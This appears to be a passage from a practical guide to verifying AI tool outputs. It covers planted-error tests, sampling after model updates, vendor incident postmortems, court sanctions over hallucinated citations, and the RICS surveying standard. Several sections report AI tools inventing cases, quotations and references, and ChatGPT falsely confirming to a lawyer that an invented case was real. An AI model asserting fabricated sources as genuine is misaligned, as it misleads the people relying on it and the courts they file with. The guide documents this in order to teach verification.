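Planting errors does not always help reviewers catch more errors than adding a second reader would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan. Unlike a second reader, though, planted errors let the firm measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

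### Measuring the clerk's detection rate

The lease firm can measure its clerk's detection rate with 50 planted errors:

1. A manager takes 50 leases whose break dates two people have confirmed and replaces each correct date with a wrong result. These should copy mistakes that the tool has really made, such as a misread digit, a rent review date, a date that a later letter changed, or "no date found" where there is one.
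2. The manager mixes them at random with the other leases and keeps a separate list. The clerk knows that the firm plants errors, but not where.
3. The clerk checks the leases as usual and marks each date as correct, wrong or unsure. "Unsure" counts as a catch if someone else then reads the lease.
4. The manager counts how many of the 50 the clerk caught, and how many correct dates he or she flagged.
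5. The manager restores all 50 correct dates, including those the clerk missed, before anyone uses the results.

Fifty errors give only an approximate rate. If the clerk catches k of them, BETA.INV(0.025, k, 51−k) and BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, 50−k) in Excel give the ends of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the clerk catches all 50, the upper end is simply 100 per cent. The last column applies each interval to the 20 wrong dates that the tool produces in a month:

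| Planted errors caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval | Real errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% | 0 to 1.4 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66–90% | 2.0 to 6.7 |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45–74% | 5.3 to 11.0 |

The firm could report the third result as "The clerk caught 40 of 50 planted errors, so we are 95 per cent confident that the detection rate for errors of these kinds is between 66 and 90 per cent." This range is precise enough to show that checking is worthwhile, because the break-even formula gives that result at both ends. The firm would need about 250 planted errors to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points either way.

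Planting all 50 errors in one month would raise the share of wrong dates from 2 per cent to about 7, and the clerk would probably catch a higher proportion of them than usual because errors would be more common. Planting ten a month for five months would raise the share only to about 3 per cent. If the firm then keeps planting ten a month, the measured catch rate will reflect the clerk's normal working conditions, and the firm will notice if that rate starts to fall.

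The manager should also count the catches for each kind of error. Suppose ten of the 50 were false "no date found" results and the clerk caught three of them. The true catch rate for that kind of error could be from 7 to 65 per cent, but is very likely below 80. Telling the clerk to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much. The firm would do better to check those leases with the keyword search described earlier and show the clerk each clause it finds.

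## Sampling, updates and errors found later

A firm's test results describe its tool and documents at the time of the test. Both can change, so a firm that stops checking every output still has to check some. It also needs a plan for errors it discovers after someone has relied on the output.

### Loosening the checks in stages

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The app scores the acne in photographs of the patient's face and picks one of eight medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of checking. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10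 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

A review beforehand can keep a wrong prescription from reaching the patient, while a weekly review can only correct it afterwards. A monthly sample mainly shows how well the app is doing, because the physician may never see most of the wrong prescriptions. This risk is easier to accept for acne cream than for most drugs, because the cream's worst effects are usually redness or peeling.

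If physicians found no errors in 100 patients, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients with no errors, that limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that each patient has one prescription, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that physicians notice every error.

To advance, Nolla must agree with the physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients it must not treat, such as pregnant women, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10 per cent. With 25 disagreements in 500, it could still be as high as 7 per cent.

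A disagreement is not always the AI's mistake. Another company in Utah, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew in its first five months. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it. Overall, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. This method favours the AI, since a second opinion on rejected cases can only raise the agreement rate. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has a better approach, which is to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other.

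Utah also changed Doctronic's conditions for advancing from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, finding no errors would have shown only that the error rate in any one group was below 11 per cent. With 250 in a group, finding no errors shows that the rate is below 1.2 per cent.

A rule that sets the sample as a percentage has a similar weakness. If Nolla's app writes 100 prescriptions in a month, a 10 per cent rule requires the physician to check only 10, and the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent even if all 10 are right. At 3,000 prescriptions a month, the physician would check 300, and if all of them were right, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1 per cent.

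### What a monthly sample can show

Suppose the lease firm's tool now gets only 0.5 per cent of dates wrong. This is below the break-even rate of 0.75 per cent, so the firm stops checking every date. Instead it takes a dip sample of 50 leases a month, a method that surveyors' professional rules also provide for. By the earlier formula for rare faults, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

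1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If an update raises the error rate to 3 per cent, the sample will contain at least one error 78 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed, it will still contain one 22 per cent of the time. Finding one error, or none, is therefore only weak evidence of whether the tool has got worse.

The firm can do better by deciding in advance how many errors will trigger a full retest:

| Leases in the sample | Errors that trigger a retest | Chance of a retest if the rate is still 0.5% | Chance of a retest if the rate is now 3% |
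|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 50 | 2 | 3% | 44% |
| 150 | 3 | 4% | 83% |
| 300 | 5 | 2% | 95% |

A larger sample is usually worth the money. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the tool makes 30 errors a month instead of 5, which costs the firm an extra £12,500 a month. With 50 leases and a trigger of two errors, the firm would take a little over two months on average to notice. With 150 leases and a trigger of three, it would notice about a month sooner. The extra 100 checks cost £300 a month, so they save more than they cost if an update this bad happens more than about once every three and a half years.

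The firm can also reach 150 leases by pooling three months of 50. This requires no extra checking and helps detect a small, lasting rise in the error rate, but it is slow. If the update came at the start of the third month, two thirds of the pool would come from the old version, and the pool's average error rate would be only 1.3 per cent. The firm should start a new pool whenever it learns of an update.

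These figures assume that whoever checks the sample finds every error. If the clerk catches only 80 per cent of the errors, the chance of finding at least one at the 3 per cent error rate falls from 78 to 70 per cent. The sample represents hundreds of leases that nobody will open, so it deserves a more careful check than usual.

Sampling by risk can help a great deal if the firm guesses the risk correctly. Suppose the update harms only the 200 scans among the month's leases, raising their error rate from 0.5 to 13 per cent and the overall rate again to 3 per cent. A random sample of 50 leases would contain about 10 scans and reach the two-error trigger 44 per cent of the time. A sample of 40 scans and 10 typed leases would reach it 97 per cent of the time. But if the update had harmed only the typed leases, with the same overall rate, that second sample would reach the trigger 11 per cent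 of the time. The firm should keep a random sample of all leases and add extra scans to it.

It also has to weight the results by each type's share of the month's leases. If it finds no errors in 25 typed leases and two in 25 scans, 4 per cent of the sample is wrong, but the estimate for the whole month is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 8%, or 1.6 per cent.

The clerk should draw the leases throughout the month. A sample taken in the first week can't reveal an update in the second.

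### Why a tool can change without notice

Commenting on Utah's Doctronic pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny, TechTarget reports. The most obvious change is a new model, which may keep the old name. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Plus and Pro subscribers have a different main model, but ChatGPT switches them to the updated Luna when they reach their message limit, so a clerk on one of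 these plans could get answers from two models in one afternoon.

Settings can also change while the model stays the same. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company traced a month of complaints, mostly about its programming tool Claude Code, to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.
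- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. As Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic, a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.
- It also changed Claude Code's standing instructions to make answers shorter.

Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. Customers who connected their own software directly to the model were unaffected. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests missed the problems because its staff used different builds of the program, the bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality.

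A provider can also make a mistake in running a model on its computers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer documents | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix fully in place by 18 September | Anthropic's own service, Amazon's and, very rarely, Google's |
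| Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic's own service |
| The program sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From late August to 4 September; to 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to the model. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. The fault that discarded words came from a bug that an earlier workaround had hidden, much as the Therac-20's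 circuits had hidden its software error. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

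New kinds of input can raise the error rate even if the provider changes nothing. The lease firm may take on a client whose leases have handwritten amendments, or replace its scanner with one that produces fainter pages. The firm can detect such changes if it counts the documents of each kind and someone checks the counts.

### Why impressions are not enough

Users' complaints were justified in both of Anthropic's cases, but people also think a tool has got worse when it hasn't. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, and changes in the questions or the website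 did not explain the rise. Returning voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers had been. With a tool like the lease reader, users can just as easily fail to notice that it has got worse, because a wrong date looks as good as a right one.

### Rerunning a fixed test

A firm needs to run a tool on the same reference set each time to tell whether the tool has changed. The lease firm could keep 400 leases with confirmed dates for this purpose. A program can score each run, so the test costs little more than the tool's usual charge.

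The firm should first keep the tool as constant as it can. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the firm should choose that over one that updates automatically, and it should set the reasoning effort and other options rather than accept the defaults. It should rerun the test before moving to a new version and after any change to its own instructions, scanner or software. A fixed version would not have prevented the faults of 2025, so the firm should also run the test every week or month, even when nothing seems to have changed. The test must use the same account, settings and software as the real work, so that the firm doesn't repeat the mistake of Anthropic's staff, who were using different builds from their customers.

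Comparing the results lease by lease shows more than comparing totals. Suppose the old version got 2 of the 400 leases wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, with nine leases going from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference overall, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of at least nine out of ten being for the worse would be 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. The firm should keep the old version and look at what the nine leases have in common.

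After the 2026 faults, Anthropic planned to release changes gradually. A customer can do something similar by running both versions on the same new leases for a few weeks and having a clerk open every lease where their outputs differ. This also covers kinds of document missing from the standing set. When the clerk finds an unusual lease, the firm can add it to the set, but it then needs to rerun the old version too, to keep the scores comparable.

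The test could still miss a small serving fault. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, only about three of the 400 test leases will be among them, and the tool may read those correctly anyway. The firm may learn of such a fault only from the provider. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the first fault began. Someone at the firm should therefore follow the provider's notices and be able to look up what the tool did weeks earlier.

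### What to do when an error is found

Suppose a dip sample on 30 June turns up a scanned lease with a break date one year too late. The clerk could correct the date and carry on, but other leases may have the same problem. The firm should work through these steps:

1. Stop using unchecked dates from the tool until the cause is clear. Utah has a similar rule for its medical pilots. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.
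2. Find the cause. The firm reruns the lease several times on the current version and, if possible, on the previous one. Suppose the old version reads the date correctly, the new one gets it wrong every time, and the log shows that the update arrived on 10 June.
3. List the outputs that may share the cause. The tool has read about 670 leases since the update, of which about 130 are scans. Checking the scans costs about £400, compared with £2,000 for all 670.
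4. Test the limits of that list. The firm checks 60 typed leases from after the update and 60 scans from before it. If it finds the same error in either group, it widens the search. If it finds none, the rate in each group is probably below 5 per cent, and the firm has to decide whether that is low enough.
5. Correct every copy. A wrong date may have passed from the spreadsheet into a calendar reminder and a letter to the client.
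6. Tell the people who relied on the wrong dates what the right ones are and whether they need to act. If a deadline may be close, the firm should warn them before it has finished the search, much as New Jersey had to notify drivers without proof that their breath-test readings were wrong.

The clerk shouldn't start with the leases that have the earliest break dates according to the tool, because if the tool gave an urgent lease too late a date, that lease would be among the last checked.

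A vendor's first list of affected models may be incomplete. On 4 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused the word-discarding fault in Haiku 3.5. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and on 12 September it added that model to its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. A customer who had checked only its Haiku outputs would have had to go back to its records.

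The firm should fix the problem, pass the standing test and check every date for a while before it goes back to checking only samples. It should also send the provider examples of the error. Anthropic wrote that users' reports of specific changes had helped it isolate the 2025 faults.

### The records that make correction possible

The firm can narrow the search to 130 leases only if it knows which version read each lease and which leases were scans. For each output, it should keep:

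- the document exactly as the tool received it, including any text that a scanning program produced
- the tool's original answer, with the date and time
- the model version, the settings, the instructions and the service through which the firm reached the model
- who or what checked the answer, what they compared it with, and any correction
- where the answer went and who received it.

It should also keep a dated list of updates, changes to its own system and test results. OpenAI keeps such a list for its published test scores. An entry for 22 September 2026 records that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because of a setup error in the earlier tests. A customer comparing the old and new scores can then see that the difference comes from a change in the test rather than in the model.

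Such records also let users investigate a problem without waiting for the provider. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing the code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in this audit, but InfoQ notes that the symptoms match closely.

A break date can matter ten years after the tool reads it, so the firm may need to keep some of these records for as long as the lease runs. The records may contain personal information, which is a reason to restrict who can open them. If the firm deletes the tool's original answers after a month, it may still be able to correct the wrong dates by rereading the leases, but it will have trouble showing which dates the tool got wrong or who relied on them.

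## What courts and professions require of users

Most rules about AI output make the person who signs the work or supplies it to a client responsible for checking it. Courts have the most detailed rules, because lawyers began citing invented cases in filings within months of ChatGPT's release and judges had to decide what counts as an adequate check.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca in New York, filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up.

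On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel found bad faith based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

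*Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a similar ruling, came eight days before *Mata* and is on a list covered by eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). But later courts usually start from *Mata*. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, began its account of the problem with *Mata* as the first "high-profile incident" in the federal courts.

### What a lawyer must check

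In June 2025 England's High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, the lawyers for a homeless man named Ayinde had cited five non-existent cases in his claim against Haringey council. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) says the argument was good and real cases would have supported it. In the other, a solicitor had filed research his client did with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases it cited did not exist.

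In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check its accuracy against authoritative sources before using it in their work. Edge (2025) explains that the duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so a solicitor in the case could not pass the blame to his client. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court also told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands these duties, and warned that it would ask about those measures in future cases. A firm therefore needs a written procedure and some evidence that people follow it.

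A tax tribunal went further in *Elden* (2026), after a party filed inaccurate case summaries written with AI. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, the tribunal required the party to attach every judgment in full for the next hearing, quote from the judgments directly, and formally state that each fact, summary and reference had been checked. These conditions also make it much easier for the judge and the other side to repeat the check.

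In the United States, the main guidance for lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since states and courts make the binding rules. In a passage that Vaquill quotes, the opinion says the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task".

One of the opinion's examples resembles the lease firm's situation. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts need not read them all, provided the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This is a form of tool qualification. The opinion doesn't specify a size for the smaller set, and a lawyer who tests 20 contracts and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 14 per cent. Under the opinion, lawyers should review the analysis and citations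 in anything that goes to a court before filing it.

New York's courts adopted a policy on AI, called Part 161, with effect from 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) allows lawyers and parties to use AI in court papers, and says that judges should not make them disclose it, because the same duties apply to every paper however someone wrote it. The policy does not cover evidence. Each court can decide whether to have its own rule on AI, and the order encourages those that want one to adopt a model text. Under the model rule, a person who uses AI to prepare a paper must:

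- understand what the tool can and cannot do, including that it can invent citations
- review the paper carefully
- independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

By signing, the person certifies that they have done the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. The rule applies equally to people without a lawyer, and the court may penalise anyone who breaks it.

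The new certificate may not cover a real case that a filing describes wrongly, because the case is not fabricated. Other duties do cover this error. In New York, a signature already certifies that a filing contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. Another 2026 rule change, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes, directly addresses part of this problem by requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

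### A breach without a sanction

In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on 2 October 2026, a court in Brooklyn explained what checking a case involves. The defendant's lawyer in this defamation suit had cited *A.M. v. City of New York*, which does not exist. He admitted that he had used AI to find cases and had not confirmed them before filing.

Judge Margo Brodie found that he had broken Rule 11. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) quotes the ruling, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on and "thereby confirm the existence and validity" of them. Looking up a case's name in a database does not meet this requirement. A citation checker can quickly find invented cases, but someone still has to read the cases that do exist.

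Brodie nevertheless imposed no sanction. Sanctions under Rule 11 are optional and must go no further than needed to deter repetition. A more junior judge had already chosen to warn the lawyer, and Brodie could overturn that choice only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Brodie added that the ruling was not an approval of the lawyer's conduct, and that the junior judge could well have punished him. Lawyers should not read the case as permission to make one mistake.

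### When the other side fails to notice

In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided on 30 March 2026, a lawyer's appeal brief cited two non-existent cases and contained a false quotation. At the hearing, the lawyer denied using AI. He later wrote to the court that he had copied the passage from another brief, which he could no longer find, and apologised for not checking it. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reprimanded him but took no further action, because the error was unintentional, he was sorry, and nobody disputed the legal point he had cited the fake cases to support.

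The court also criticised the opposing lawyers, saying their failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear*, 2026). The firm points out that the court did not create a formal duty to check an opponent's work, though EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) says the law may be "edging toward" one. The ABA Journal reports that a federal court in Mississippi has made a similar criticism, and that lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations might not be punished, but the court may still refuse what they ask for.

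A lawyer who answers a brief will normally read the main cases in it anyway. But the false cases in *Dec* were in a section on the standard of review, which is how closely an appeal court examines the earlier decision. Both sides agreed on the standard, so an opponent had little reason to look at that section. Looking up every citation automatically covers such passages with little effort. In a New York bankruptcy case in April 2026, lawyers found invented cases in the other side's emergency motion and told the other side, which then reported its errors to the court.

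### What to do after filing a false citation

Courts agree that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but differ on the penalties, as Kegler Brown found when comparing *Dec* with another appeal decision from the same week. What the lawyer does once the error is known seems to matter a great deal:

| Case | What the lawyers did afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Made false and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
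| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the false cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204.38 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming when the court asked for an explanation | $2,500 |
| *Dec v. Mullin*, March 2026 | Denied using AI, then explained the source and apologised | Reprimand |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI or apologising | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
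| *Mercante v. Tarzia*, October 2026 | Withdrew the citation and admitted not checking it | Warning |

The amounts also depend on how many citations were false and how much work they caused, so the table cannot show how much candour reduces a penalty. But according to Vaquill, the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more openness would or might have led to a lighter one. The court in *Lnu* told lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to explain the source of the error. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer filed more false citations during the court's inquiry into the first ones, and his client lost the case.

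A draft that an AI tool has corrected needs checking too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

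### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Some entries record only a warning.

The database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill counted 885 American cases involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. About 20 involved others, such as expert witnesses. The number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by that date.

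Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases of all kinds in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. However, Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall may be real, or some decisions from those months may still be missing because the database is partly crowd-sourced.

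These counts show that sanctions have not stopped the problem, even among lawyers, who have had more than three years to hear about *Mata*. We can't tell from them whether sanctions have reduced it, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and one in 100 contains a false citation, which makes 100 cases. If they file 50,000 the next year and one in 250 contains one, the number of cases doubles to 200, even though lawyers have become much more careful.

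The number of filings at risk has probably grown quickly. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy on 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer brought about 11 per cent of these cases over the long term and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. More than 18 per cent of the 2026 complaints in a sample appeared to contain AI-written text. Many people without a lawyer are in court for the first time and may never have heard of sanctions.

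The count also depends on how often someone notices a false citation and a judge writes about it. It will rise if courts start running automatic checks, and fall if judges get tired of the subject and ignore false citations. It could also fall because the tools improve.

Fines alone may not deter much. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. If one in 20 briefs with a false citation led to a payment of that size, the average cost would be $150 per such brief, less than many lawyers charge for an hour of checking. Suspension or damage to a lawyer's reputation may deter more.

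A court could measure the effect of sanctions by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. It could then compare the share of filings with a false citation before and after it changed its penalties. Comparing strict courts with lenient ones would be less reliable, since a court may have become strict because it already had more false citations.

### The surveyors' standard

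Surveyors value and inspect property and advise on leases, among other work. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), has one of the most detailed sets of rules on AI. The requirements in its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), have applied worldwide to RICS members and the firms it regulates since 9 March 2026. RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do so too.

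The rules apply when AI output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. The surveyor asks whether and how the output can influence the service. A document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report counts, as does a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. If RICS regulates the lease firm, its break dates almost certainly count, because clients act on them. A program that only arranges the firm's meetings probably doesn't count. A firm that decides its use of AI has a material impact must record the decision and the reasons.

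Before using such a tool, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate way to do the task, considering the alternatives and the risk of errors and bias. It must keep a register of its AI tools that lists each tool's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It also needs a policy that covers training and human control, and a risk register that the responsible staff must update at least every quarter. It may upload confidential data only if the people affected have agreed in writing and it has taken reasonable steps to rule out an unacceptable risk.

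A firm that buys a tool must send the supplier written questions. They must at least cover the tool's environmental impact, who helped to develop it, compliance with data law, permission to use personal data, the quality of the training data and the supplier's liability. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm must identify the resulting risks and enter them in the risk register. The firm doesn't have to ask about the tool's error rate. It must record how far anyone has tested the tool for fitness for purpose, but the standard sets no minimum amount of testing, so a firm could apparently record that there had been none. A careful buyer would also ask for the error rate and run its own acceptance test.

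The surveyor then has to decide whether the output is reliable and write the decision down. Pullinger and Rowlands specify five things that this document must contain. For a break date in the lease of a warehouse, it might read as follows:

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The file contains every amendment to the lease. |
| Areas of concern, including the underlying data | The tool may have missed an amendment. We do not know whether its training data included leases like this one. |
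| Reason for each concern | In our tests, most of the wrong dates came from later letters. The supplier did not answer our question about training data. |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A surveyor has read the whole file, and the landlord's agent has confirmed that there are no other letters. This deals with both concerns. |
| Effect on reliability, and conclusion | The remaining risk is small. The date can reasonably be used in our advice to the client. |

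A qualified surveyor must write the decision or supervise whoever does. The document must name that surveyor, who accepts responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor concludes that the output is not fit to use, the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

Writing such a document for each of 1,000 leases a month would take far longer than reading the dates by hand. Under the standard, this is generally unnecessary when a firm produces outputs automatically or in high volume. Instead, the firm must take random dip samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including unchecked ones. Pullinger and Rowlands do not say how large or frequent the samples should be. The lease firm could probably comply by checking 50 leases a month, although a sample that small would be slow to reveal a rise in the error rate.

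The standard also requires the firm to tell clients in writing, before it uses the tool, when and why it will do so. The firm's terms must explain how a client can object, seek redress or, if possible, opt out. On request, the firm must give a client written details of the tool, its limitations, the checks made before buying it and the decisions about its reliability. Someone judging whether a firm has complied can start by asking for these documents.

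### Consultants and researchers

Where no professional standard applies, the contract may determine the consequences of errors. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited publications that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. The government department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

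The refund covered the last instalment of the fee. A client that wants more protection can write the check into the contract. As in *Elden*, it could require a copy of each source, the exact passage supporting each claim and a signed statement that a named person has compared them. It could also make the final payment depend on a random check of the references.

Academic publishing enforces the duty to verify through rejection more than refunds. In 2026, ICLR was one of the AI conferences that ran automatic reference checks. It made authors responsible for everything in their papers, including text written by AI, and required them to disclose significant AI use. Its organisers treated invented references as a breach of the conference's code of ethics and rejected papers containing them without completing the review.

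### Negligence in using AI and in not using it

A professional who breaks no specific rule can still be liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how English law treats harm that AI causes unintentionally. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published this statement in July 2026. It is not binding, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

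Professionals who fail to oversee an AI tool's outputs are likely to be negligent, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. They should also investigate a tool before using it for clients, make sure it has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. A court would compare their conduct with that of a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism, using expert evidence and any rules or guidance from their professional body. The RICS standard for surveyors will therefore probably influence negligence claims as well as disciplinary cases.

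The same test can make it negligent not to use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the Taskforce's three examples:

- a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large number of similar transactions
- a solicitor in a large commercial case who does not advise the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing documents.

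The solicitor only has to raise the option, and the client can refuse. The radiologist's duty depends on whether the system is effective, and a hospital cannot establish that from the supplier's figures alone, as Epic's sepsis model showed. A radiologist who uses the system still has to look at the scan.

In England, medicine's version of the reasonable-care test is named after the 1957 case *Bolam*. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of clinicians in the same field would have accepted what he or she did as proper. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that this test still applies when clinicians use AI. Unlike the RICS standard, the test does not require a register, a written decision or a sample. A court applies it after a patient has been harmed, using expert evidence about what other clinicians do.

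This gives clinicians more freedom than surveyors but less certainty. If most radiologists checked AI results only briefly, a brief check might become acceptable practice, although a court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. As more hospitals adopt a good system, fewer colleagues will defend a radiologist's choice to work without it. RICS requires a written assessment only from firms that use AI, but a firm that decides against a widely used tool would be wise to record its reasons too.

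## Whether the duty should rest on users alone

Courts and professional bodies hold the user responsible for almost every error in an AI tool's output. Under the RICS standard, for example, a surveying firm remains accountable even if its supplier doesn't answer its questions. Critics object that this makes users responsible for faults that only the provider could find.

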